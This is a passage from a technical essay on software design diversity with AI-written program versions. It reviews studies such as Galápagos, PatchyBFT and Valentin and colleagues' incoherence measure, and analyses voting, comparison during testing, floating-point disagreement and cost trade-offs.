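| Writing from a specification | Gaps in the specification, and misunderstandings common among models | Slips that exist only in the old program |
| Rewriting a program in the same language | The old program's misunderstandings, and the limits of its interface | Slips that the model notices or happens not to repeat |
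| Translating a program | The same as for rewriting | The same, and mistakes that the new language prevents |

### What survives a translation

*Unlocking LLM Repair Capabilities Through Cross-Language Translation and Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) describes a system that translates a faulty program into another language, repairs it there and translates it back. The researchers compared test results before and after the first translation, across 11 languages. Of 4,318 wrong-answer results, 3,881 (90%) stayed the same, and so did all 3,021 timeouts. Pairing a program with its translation would not have helped on those tests. The faults that disappeared mostly depended on the language. For example, a C program with a missing semicolon worked in Python, which doesn't need one, and a C program that ran out of memory passed in Rust.

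Security faults also tend to survive translation. In *When Code Crosses Borders*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had five models translate 720 files, some with a known vulnerability and some with it patched. Security researchers found the vulnerability still present in 65.4% of the translations of vulnerable files. The rate was 54.5% for translations from C or C++ to Rust, even though those files contained memory errors, which Rust is meant to prevent.

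Translation also added vulnerabilities to 36.9% of the patched files. This gives the two versions different faults, but only by making one of them worse. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

A much larger example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports using Claude for much of Bun's translation from the language Zig to Rust. He first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to map patterns in the Zig code closely onto Rust, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Quotations from *Rewriting Bun in Rust* describe the aim as a "mechanical port" of all 535,496 lines, with as few changes in behaviour as possible.

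A Russian news report, *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), says that Bun's Rust release fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release. The team also found 19 things that the port had broken, and says it has fixed them. The two programs therefore had at least some different faults. But the team also ran 11 rounds of security review after the translation, so changing the language may not explain all 128 fixes. These counts also don't show how many undiscovered bugs the two programs share. A port that follows the original design as closely as possible is likely to keep the design's mistakes.

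### Galápagos: versions that provably agree

*Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) uses rewriting to protect programs against faulty compilers. A compiler first turns source code into an intermediate form, then optimises that form and produces machine code. A bug in the later stages can make a correct program give wrong answers without warning.

The researchers took 30 C functions from six widely used open-source projects, including OpenSSL and FFmpeg. The functions were 2 to 34 lines long, called no other functions and changed nothing outside themselves. The researchers gave each function to GPT-4o and asked for "different but equivalent" substitutes with the same signature, the line that declares the types of a function's inputs and output. The model wrote ten substitutes in C and ten in Go for each function. Galápagos then put them through four checks. The last check tries to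 prove mathematically that a substitute's intermediate form gives the same result as the original's for every input.

| Substitutes remaining after each check | C | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 300 | 300 |
| Compiled on their own | 298 | 278 |
| Compiled inside the project | 288 | 229 |
| Passed the tests | 248 | 207 |
| Proved equivalent | 97 | 73 |
| Distinct machine code after full optimisation | 72 | 21 |

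The tests didn't catch every incorrect substitute. One substitute for a function from the cryptography library libsodium passed them, but the checker found a pair of inputs for which the substitute returned about 7 billion instead of 13 trillion. The checker couldn't handle some code, so other substitutes that it didn't verify may have been correct.

The last row shows that changing the language doesn't guarantee distinct versions. Most of the equivalent Go substitutes compiled to the same machine code as another substitute, while most of the C ones stayed distinct. However, the Go substitutes differed more from the original in the kinds of processor instructions they used.

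Galápagos joins the original and its proved substitutes into one function, which runs them all, returns an answer if they all agree, and stops the program if they don't. The researchers tried this on three known bugs in Clang, a C compiler, using 11, 11 and 3 versions. Each time, Clang mistranslated only the original, so the versions disagreed and the program stopped instead of continuing with a wrong value. Running two versions takes about twice as long as running one.

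The equivalence proof that makes this safe also means the substitutes can't protect against mistakes in the original. If the original gives a wrong answer on some input, every equivalent substitute gives the same wrong answer, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Comparison can still catch compiler bugs, because they arise after the step that the proof covers and often depend on exactly how the source code is written.

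A strict equivalence check removes exactly the versions that would help, because they give different results where the original fails. If a checker used Bloch's faulty Java binary search as its reference, it would probably accept the recursive version, which overflows on the same arrays, and reject the repaired one.

### PatchyBFT: rewriting the parts of a replicated system

A replicated system runs copies of a program on several computers, which agree on the order of incoming requests so that they all stay in the same state. It needs 2f + 1 copies in total to tolerate f that crash, and 3f + 1 to tolerate f that behave arbitrarily, perhaps because an attacker controls them. Four copies can therefore survive one arbitrary failure but not two at once. If all four run the same code, a single bug can affect them all.

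*PATCHYBFT* (Vogel, Berger and Kapitza, September 2026) used language models to give each copy of a program different code. It covered three Rust programs: Themis, Openraft and a HotStuff implementation. Themis and the HotStuff implementation tolerate arbitrary failures, and Openraft tolerates crashes.

They first considered telling the models only what each function should do, which would have kept the models from copying its mistakes. This failed because the existing code explained its purpose too poorly. Even with more explanation, the new functions didn't fit the rest of the program. The final prompt therefore contains the whole function, the data structures it uses and the functions it calls. It asks for an alternative with the same signature and tells the model to fix any bug it finds. Each answer is a patch that replaces one function, and PatchyBFT checks it in this order:

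1. **Build:** The program must compile with the patch in place.
2. **Tests:** It must pass the project's existing tests.
3. **Clone detection:** The patch must be more than a lightly edited copy of the original or of an earlier patch. The aim is a type-4 clone, which does the same job with different syntax. The detector is strict, and eight copied lines out of 55 can be enough for a rejection.
4. **Compiled code:** The function's machine code must also differ, because a compiler can turn two different-looking functions into the same instructions. The comparison ignores trivial differences, such as where the function sits in memory.
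5. **Live run:** One patched copy runs with three unpatched ones. The researchers crash the leader, which is the copy that proposes the order of requests, and check that the others replace it and carry on.
6. **Stress test:** Four copies, each with its own mixture of patches, run together in a simulator that can replay a failure exactly.

For Themis, 6.5% of the patches from three open models passed all the checks, compared with 19.4% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A successful patch cost less than ten cents, so the low rate matters little in practice. Of the 1,224 Themis patches that compiled, 1,201 also passed the tests and the live run, so most rejected patches must have failed to compile or been too similar to existing code.

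Without the instruction to write something different, more patches failed the two similarity checks. Temperature hardly mattered, even between 0 and 2.

After two rounds of generation, the researchers could replace up to 65% of a program's lines. Openraft was harder to vary, partly because nine of its functions were over 100 lines long and no patch for any of them succeeded.

Unchanged lines limit the benefit. If 35% of each copy's failures came from lines that all four copies share, the system would be less than three times as reliable as a single copy, even if the other failures were completely independent. The actual share depends on where the bugs are, because a few unchanged lines could contain most of them.

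#### What the stress test found

The researchers ran the patched copies of Themis in 100 different combinations, crashing the leader after 20 seconds each time. They first found three faulty patches in functions that the existing tests didn't cover. They added tests and removed those patches, but three of the 100 runs still failed. In those runs, the copies couldn't replace the leader because their patches, which had each worked alone, didn't work together. Copies that exchange messages can fail because of their differences, a risk that ordinary N-version systems with separate outputs largely avoid.

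All 100 runs succeeded after the researchers removed four more patches, but this is partly due to selection because they chose the patches they blamed for the failures. Themis then ran for 24 hours with four different copies and processed about 3.3 billion requests without a fault. This is good evidence that the remaining patches work in normal use, but much weaker evidence that they can handle rare messages or deliberate attacks.

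#### Three bugs that rewriting removed

Before the main evaluation, Vogel and colleagues tested whether rewrites could remove three existing bugs that the prompt didn't mention. One was an unpublished bug in Themis, which failed to check who had sent a message and who it was meant for, so a malicious copy could impersonate another. The other two were published vulnerabilities in Rust code. The models' rewrites removed all three.

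A rewritten version doesn't have to keep every mistake of the original. The models' training data could have included the two published bugs and their fixes, but not the unpublished one. The examples don't show how often rewriting removes bugs, and the general prompt includes an instruction to fix them. If every rewrite removes a bug, a team could install one corrected version everywhere. Variety helps only with bugs that some rewrites remove and others keep, or with new bugs that differ between rewrites.

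The researchers also did not measure how often two rewritten copies fail on the same input. They say their work "cannot show fault-independence" and that they checked for different source and machine code instead. They calculate that a system would stay safe if rewriting introduced bugs into 10% of functions, as long as those bugs were at least 90% independent and attackers could exploit only 3.7% of them. The 90% independence is an assumption, and the experiments on AI-written versions give little reason to rely on it.

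### What a fixed interface rules out

Galápagos and PatchyBFT both require the new function to have the same signature as the old one, so that the rest of the program can use it without other changes. *ENCRUST* (2026) points out that when translating C into Rust, changing a function's signature means changing every place that calls it, which takes more work in larger projects.

Limiting each patch to one function also helped PatchyBFT because such patches can be combined freely, whereas patches for a change that affects several functions would have to be used together.

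But some mistakes are in the interface. Themis had a second bug in how it calculated the number of matching replies a client needs before it accepts an answer. It used the total number of copies instead of the number of faulty copies the system is meant to tolerate. The human fix passes that number to the function as an extra input. In its written reasoning, a model identified the mistake, but it kept the wrong calculation because the prompt did not allow it to change the function's signature.

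The same restriction applies to data that several functions share. If they all read the same list, rewriting one of them can't replace the list with a hash table. Models rarely change data structures even when they write a whole program, and rewriting one function at a time gives them even less opportunity. If the interface passes a value as a 32-bit number, every version is limited to 32 bits for that value, whatever its algorithm. Vogel and colleagues suggest rewriting connected functions together, which would allow deeper changes but produce fewer interchangeable parts.

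### When AI writes the whole system several times

Writing a complete system from a specification avoids most of these limits. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes agents that recreated existing programs, such as the build tool make, without being able to see or run the originals. Some of the agents' algorithms and designs were weaker than those in the originals and some were stronger, so the agents were not simply reproducing them. The main difficulty was checking the results. Tests written from the same specification as the program were less informative than using the new make to build real software.

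In *Jas*, Hickey (2026) worked with Claude in the evenings and built five versions of a drawing application in seven weeks, spending an estimated 120 to 160 hours. The versions in Rust, Swift, OCaml and Python are more complete than the fifth, which runs in a browser. Hickey presents the method as a revival of N-version programming.

All five versions share a specification of about 23,000 lines, which describes the application's panels, tools, menus and behaviour in a structured text format. Each version reads it at start-up to build its interface. The program that interprets the specification began in Python, and Hickey reused it or ported it to the other languages. Each version also has its own code for whatever the specification can't express. For the panel where users choose a colour, the shared specification is 890 lines, and the additional code ranges from none in OCaml to 1,309 lines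 in Rust.

A mistake in the specification therefore reaches every version. Hickey writes that the versions are not independent and that they also share whatever Claude learned in training. He looked for disagreements between them, mostly by working through numbered lists of actions by hand in each version. He did not combine their outputs by vote or measure how often they failed together.

The disagreements he reports show what a vote would have done. In the colour panel, the four more complete versions initially behaved as follows:

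| Situation | Versions with the unwanted behaviour | Result of a vote among the four |
|---|---|---|
| A user makes a colour fully grey and then restores its strength, and it comes back red | 2 (Python and Rust) | A tie |
| A user sets black ink to 100% and then lowers it, and the original colour is lost | 3 | The unwanted behaviour wins |
| A user types a colour code and presses OK, and the old colour returns | 1 (Python) | The unwanted behaviour loses |

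The specification did not define what should happen in the first two situations, and several versions shared the same poor behavior. In the second situation, a vote would have hidden the problem, but comparing the versions revealed it because one behaved differently. If all four had behaved the same way, comparing them would not have revealed it either.

Hickey found that the second version exposed most of the gaps in the specification and the third exposed some subtler ones. Later versions mainly confirmed that earlier corrections had reached them. He thinks three or four versions would have given most of the benefit. Derek Jones, in a June 2026 post to a system-safety mailing list, dismisses the five languages as "just for bragging rights" and argues that the problem of correctness has moved from the code to the specification. The colour panel partly supports Jones's argument, although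 the third mistake in the table was in how one version handled the dialog.

### Has anyone forced different divisions into parts?

No published study appears to have measured how often versions fail together when models are told to divide the same component in different ways. Nogueira and colleagues varied only the model, language and prompt style. In the missile-launch experiment, Ron and colleagues gave their coding agents no outline of the code, so the agents could divide it in any way. The analysis doesn't compare the divisions they chose. The chess programs that Acher and Jézéquel collected in 17 languages mostly followed one overall plan.

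*Skeleton Coding* (2026) comes closest to providing a method. The researchers gave an agent the intended structure of a program in increasing detail. They started with a written design, then listed the modules and functions with their signatures, then added conditions each function must satisfy, and finally rules for how the functions work together. They measured the effect on correctness, code quality and cost. Someone could use the same technique to give two agents different outlines for one task and compare their failures.

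Factovisors shows why this might help. One outline could require a function that breaks m into prime factors and another that counts those factors in n!. If the first function returns each prime only once and the second needs repeated primes to be listed repeatedly, the program will treat 4 as 2. Another outline could require a single loop that goes through the numbers from 1 to n, dividing what remains of m by the largest factor it shares with each number. The answer is yes if m ends up as 1. This version avoids that fault because it doesn't pass a list of primes between functions. It also gives the right answer for m = 0, on which the two earlier versions both failed.

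But the second outline also changes the algorithm, so comparing these two versions couldn't show whether the division or the algorithm made the difference. A fair test would also need two outlines that divide the same algorithm differently. For example, one could separate the factoring from the counting, while the other could use a single function to find a prime and check that n! contains it often enough.

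## When is a varied set worth more than one good version?

The value of a varied set depends largely on what happens when its versions disagree. A system can take a majority vote or fall back on a safe action. Or a team can compare the versions during testing, find out which is right and install only that one. Versions too alike for a vote may still differ enough for testing.

### Voting, falling back and comparing

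A majority vote needs most versions to be right on each input, but it usually gives the system an answer without anyone stepping in. This suits a component that can't stop, such as an aircraft's flight controls.

A one-out-of-two system needs only one right version, but it also needs a safe way to handle disagreement between the two. A reactor can shut down, and other systems can check the answers. *A Second Generation Experiment in Fault-Tolerant Software* (Knight, 1986) describes the recovery block, which runs one version, tests its result and runs another only if the test fails. Many components have neither a safe default nor a way to check answers. In Factovisors, "no" isn't a safer answer than "yes", and the system can't tell from the answer alone whether it is right.

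When versions are compared during testing, one differing answer is enough to flag a possible fault. A person, or a slower but more trustworthy program, then decides which answer is right.

The missile-launch experiment shows how much the choice matters. Of the 48 versions that Ron and colleagues tested, 16 failed on the same inputs because of the circle mistake. Counting all the possible sets gives these results:

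| Use | The mistake gets through if | Share of possible sets |
|---|---|---|
| One version | It has the mistake | 33.3% |
| Majority of three | At least two have it | 25.4% |
| One-out-of-two system with a safe default | Both have it | 10.6% |
| Comparison of three during testing | All three have it | 3.2% |

Comparison is the use least affected by shared mistakes, but it works only if the testers run an input that triggers the mistake. The 200 random tests of the initial screen would probably miss it, but 10,000 have a 98% chance of including such an input. Nobody has to work out the right answers in advance, so the extra tests need little more than computer time. If all the versions contain the mistake, their outputs won't differ because of it, and none of these uses will detect it.

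Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, calculated how good the versions need to be. The calculation assumes that a fault in one version makes a fault in another no more likely, and that faulty versions always fail together. If p is the probability that a version has no faults, then

P(at least two of three have no faults) = p²(3 − 2p)

P(at least one of two has no faults) = 1 − (1 − p)²

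The last column below adds the cost of a safe default, which is that a single faulty version can trigger it for no reason.

| One version has no faults | A majority of three has no faults | At least one of two has no faults | At least one of two is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 75% | 84% | 94% | 44% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 19% |
| 99% | 99.97% | 99.99% | 2% |

Voting among versions is no better than using one version when half of them are faulty, and its relative benefit grows as the versions improve. AI-written versions often share mistakes, so voting probably helps them less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

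### Investigate every disagreement

Comparing human-written programs during testing has a good record of finding faults. In one experiment with three reactor-protection programs, it found 31 of 33 known faults. In two other experiments, it found only 18 of 27 and 123 of 270. Bishop suggests that part of the difference comes from how faults were counted. The reactor researchers examined all three programs whenever any two disagreed. The other experiments counted a fault only if a majority vote identified it, so they missed cases where two programs shared a mistake and outvoted the correct one.

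Comparing versions' intermediate results can reveal more errors than comparing only their final answers. Suppose a program answers "yes" if any of several conditions is met, and two versions each get the same condition wrong on 1% of inputs, independently of each other. If the other conditions are all unmet on only 1% of inputs, each version's error changes its final answer on 1 input in 10,000. Comparing the two versions' results for that condition would reveal the errors 100 times as often.

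This masking also makes the visible failures coincide more often. Both versions give a wrong final answer on 1 input in a million, 100 times the rate expected if these failures were independent, even though the underlying errors are independent.

### When correct versions disagree

Two correct versions can also disagree because they round numbers differently. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that versions are not guaranteed to reach the same decision when they compare the results of limited-precision calculations. Some of the coding agents' angle failures were of this kind.

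For example, a depot has three crates that weigh 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 tonnes. It refuses loads above 0.6 tonnes. For any other load, it sends a large lorry if three such loads would weigh at least 1.8 tonnes, and a small lorry if not. Computers usually store decimals as the nearest available binary fraction, so the method of calculation affects the last digit. With ordinary 64-bit numbers, three versions behave as follows:

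| | Adds 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 | Adds 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 | Counts whole tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.6000000000000001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Above 0.6? | Yes | No | No |
| Three loads | Not calculated | 1.7999999999999998 | 1.8 |
| At least 1.8? | Not asked | No | Yes |
| Action | Refuse the load | Small lorry | Large lorry |

The three versions choose three different actions, so there is no majority. If the rule had only its first threshold, the vote would overrule the first version because of an error of about a tenth of a nanogram. If two of the three versions added the weights in the first order, the vote would overrule the version whose arithmetic was exact.

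Copies of one program normally round in the same way, so asking for different algorithms makes this problem more likely.

A tolerance doesn't solve it. If the depot refuses only loads above 0.601 tonnes, versions can still disagree about loads close to 0.601. Rounding first has the same weakness near the point where numbers start to round up. The textbook chapter *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues* gives the theorem behind this. A rule that always turns two neighbouring numbers into the same number must treat 1 like 2, 2 like 3, and so on, so it turns every number into the same one and makes the comparison useless.

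The practical remedies have their own limits:

| Remedy | Limit |
|---|---|
| The versions exchange an intermediate value and agree on it before comparing it with a threshold | Every version has to calculate that value, which restricts how different the designs can be |
| A version warns the voter when its value is close to a threshold, and the voter ignores its answer | Fewer votes remain, possibly none |
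| The system switches to a backup or a safe state | The system must have one |

How long a disagreement lasts depends on what the versions store. If each answer depends only on the latest inputs, the disagreement ends when the inputs move away from the threshold. A disagreement about an aircraft's flight mode, which may depend on height, also ends if the versions keep checking the height. But if one version marks a sensor as failed and ignores it from then on, the versions may never agree again, and the chapter's only remedies are a backup or a safe state.

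Some components avoid the problem. Factovisors uses only whole numbers, and railway signalling works mostly with states such as on and off. Canada's CANDU reactors have two different computer systems that control separate shutdown mechanisms, so no vote is needed.

### Disagreement as a sign of error

If each input has only one right answer, two programs that disagree can't both be right. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, use this to estimate errors without an oracle. They define incoherence as the probability that two programs, generated separately by one model for the same task, give different answers to a random input. Whenever the programs disagree, at least one is wrong, so

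P(the two disagree) ≤ P(the first is wrong) + P(the second is wrong) = 2 × P(a program is wrong)

If programs disagree on 6% of inputs, the average program is wrong on at least 3%. The disagreement rate doesn't set an upper limit on the error rate, because the programs can all give the same wrong answer.

The researchers tested 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. For each task, they generated ten programs and ran them on 1,000 inputs. Disagreement revealed 69% of the MBPP tasks with errors and 66% of those in HumanEval. For GPT-4o, the share rose with the number of programs:

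| Programs per task | MBPP tasks with errors detected | HumanEval tasks with errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 33% |
| 5 | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | 72% | 70% |
| 50 | 81% | 82% |

Ten programs for each of the 426 MBPP tasks cost about $9 in total. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased detection on MBPP from 54% to 81%, while raising the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 increased it only from 68% to 74%. More varied programs therefore helped more than extra inputs did. Valentin and colleagues didn't test whether asking for different algorithms would help further.

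Agreement was much less informative. On MBPP tasks where the programs never disagreed, they were still wrong on 19% of inputs on average, compared with 30% across all tasks. The programs must share almost all of these errors. Some may come from ambiguous task descriptions that were misinterpreted the same way in every program.

The method also depends on the task having one right answer. If a task allows any shortest route, two correct programs may choose different ones, so testers would need to check each route's length instead.

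### Choosing one program with the help of several languages

Variety can also help a model find a correct program, even if the final system runs only one. Xue, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Programming Language Ensemble for Code Generation in Large Language Model*, first asked a model for a Python program. If it failed the tests available to the model, they asked for a Java program, had the model translate it into Python and tested the result. If that failed too, they tried C++. They then evaluated the chosen program on hidden tests.

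Xue and colleagues' method raised the share of correct programs on HumanEval from 86.5% to 93.4% for Llama 3.1 405B and from 86.9% to 88.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a version of the benchmark with more hidden tests, GPT-3.5 gained less than one percentage point. The largest gain in the paper, 17.9 points, came from combining the method with a search procedure of up to eight rounds. The researchers didn't compare their method with the same number of extra attempts in Python, so part of the benefit may come from trying again.

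Later methods handle testing more carefully. *Multi-Agent Strategies for Bridging Programming Language Gaps in Code Generation* (2025) describes a method that checks and repairs the test runner before trying another language, because a faulty runner can reject a correct program. *CodeChemist* (2025) allows small numerical differences and converts outputs to a common format, since Python prints `True` where other languages print `true`.

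*PerfArena* (2026) shows how much newer models could gain from this approach. It covers 1,287 combinations of a model and a problem, with attempts in up to seven languages. In 89.2% of them, the model's programs were correct in every language, and in 10.3% they were correct in only some. Only six combinations had no correct program, so a perfect method of choosing would almost always have found one. But each model wrote only one program per language for each problem, and another attempt in the same language might have helped just as much.

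Choosing is harder without good tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) describes a method that groups programs passing exactly the same generated tests and gives each group a score:

score = number of tests passed × √(number of programs in the group)

Nine programs that pass six tests score 18, and four programs that pass eight tests score 16, so the rule selects one of the nine. If the nine share a mistake, the selected program is wrong.

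*rStar-Coder* (2025) relies on agreement even more. It generates 16 programs for a new problem and, if most of them give identical outputs on every test input, treats the shared outputs as correct. This can filter out unrelated errors, but it would also accept a mistake that most of the programs share.

### What the extra versions cost

Writing another version takes little effort, but the result may be poor. About half of the Pascal programs that commercial models wrote for the 3n+1 problem were unusable. A version that passes the tests still uses processor time whenever the system runs, and someone has to maintain it.

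Each gap in the specification may also have to be fixed in every version. Bishop reports that teams in the NASA experiment with 20 programs asked an average of 150 questions each about the specification, compared with 11 per team in a later flight-control experiment. Hickey found that testing the five versions of the drawing application by hand took more of the remaining time than writing the specification or the code. The colour panel alone had 98 numbered checks to repeat in each version.

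A team that uses the extra versions only for testing can discard them afterwards. It still has to resolve disagreements between the versions, but it has only one program to run and maintain.

### Could the same effort improve one version more?

Comparing a set with one ordinary version ignores what the team could have done with the extra money the set costs. Knight planned to test whether several versions are more reliable than one version built for the same total cost, but the researchers dropped this test because they couldn't afford enough programs. The 2026 experiments on AI-written versions didn't match costs either.

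The simplest alternative to a varied set is to use the strongest model alone. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, the most reliable pair of models, combined by voting, did slightly worse than the better of the two did alone.

More testing can also be a better use of effort than voting. In the later flight-control experiment, 7 of 12 versions had no known faults after one round of acceptance tests, so 64% of the possible groups of three had a majority of such versions. After another round, 11 of the 12 had no known faults, so a single version chosen at random had a 92% chance of having none. Before the extra tests, voting still reduced the average failure rate by a factor of about 13.

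A clearer specification helps with misunderstandings, and comparing versions is a good way to find what needs clarifying. When teams in England, Norway and Finland compared their original reactor-protection programs, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the specification. Five of these faults affected one version and two affected two, and the differences in interpretation revealed the gaps.

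Machine-checked proofs became much less work to produce in 2026, as language models learned to write both programs and proofs. A proof can rule out a mistake that every version would make, which comparing the versions would miss. For example, a formal specification of the circle condition could require that some point lies within the given radius of all three radar points. A program that uses the circle through the three points can't satisfy this for every input. The person writing the specification doesn't need to know about that mistake for the proof to rule it out.

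A proof guarantees that a program works only if its specification and its model of the computer are correct. If the specification for 3n+1 wrongly assumes that i is never larger than j, the checker will accept a program that fails when i is larger. If a proof about binary search treats whole numbers as unlimited, it won't reveal the overflow. Separately written versions may still help, because a disagreement between them can expose the false assumption.

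### A procedure for deciding

A team could decide whether to keep a varied set as follows:

1. Have a model write two or three versions from the draft specification, investigate every disagreement and correct the specification.
2. Write several new versions under each constraint, such as a named algorithm or language, in separate sessions. Ask the strongest available model for several versions without any constraint as well.
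3. Check that each version obeyed its constraint. A compiler can confirm the language, but someone has to identify the algorithm and look for shared libraries.
4. Remove versions that fail a basic set of tests.
5. Run the rest on many random inputs and on difficult ones, including zero, the largest allowed values, and numbers just above and below each threshold. Compare intermediate results where possible, and have a person or a stronger check settle every disagreement. Check some answers on which all the versions agree too.
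6. Count how often each pair fails together, and compare this with the number expected if their failures were independent.
7. Choose the best set and the best single version, spend the same amount on improving each, and compare them on new inputs. Keep the set only if it does better by enough to justify its running costs.

New inputs matter in the last step because a set chosen from many candidates tends to perform better on the inputs used to choose it than on others.

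The comparison between a varied set and a single version should match how the set will be used. Suppose versions A, B and C fail on 40, 60 and 70 of 10,000 inputs. A and B both fail on 8 of these inputs, A and C on 12, and B and C on 30. No input makes all three fail.

| Arrangement | Failures in 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|
| A alone | 40 |
| Majority of A, B and C | 50 |
| A and B with a safe default | 8 |

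The vote is worse than A alone. A and B fail together more than 30 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, yet they make a good pair if the component has a safe default. The drawback is that the system falls back on the default for 84 inputs on which only one of the two is wrong. If the component has no safe default, the team should install A and use B and C only for testing.

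If nothing fails on the new inputs, the test can't show that the set is better, and the single version is the cheaper choice. A team might still keep a pair of versions where a rare failure would be very serious, but it would be relying on judgement instead of measurement. Martyn Thomas, replying to Derek Jones on the system-safety mailing list in June 2026, hoped for more research before anyone claims the technique is good enough for safety systems.
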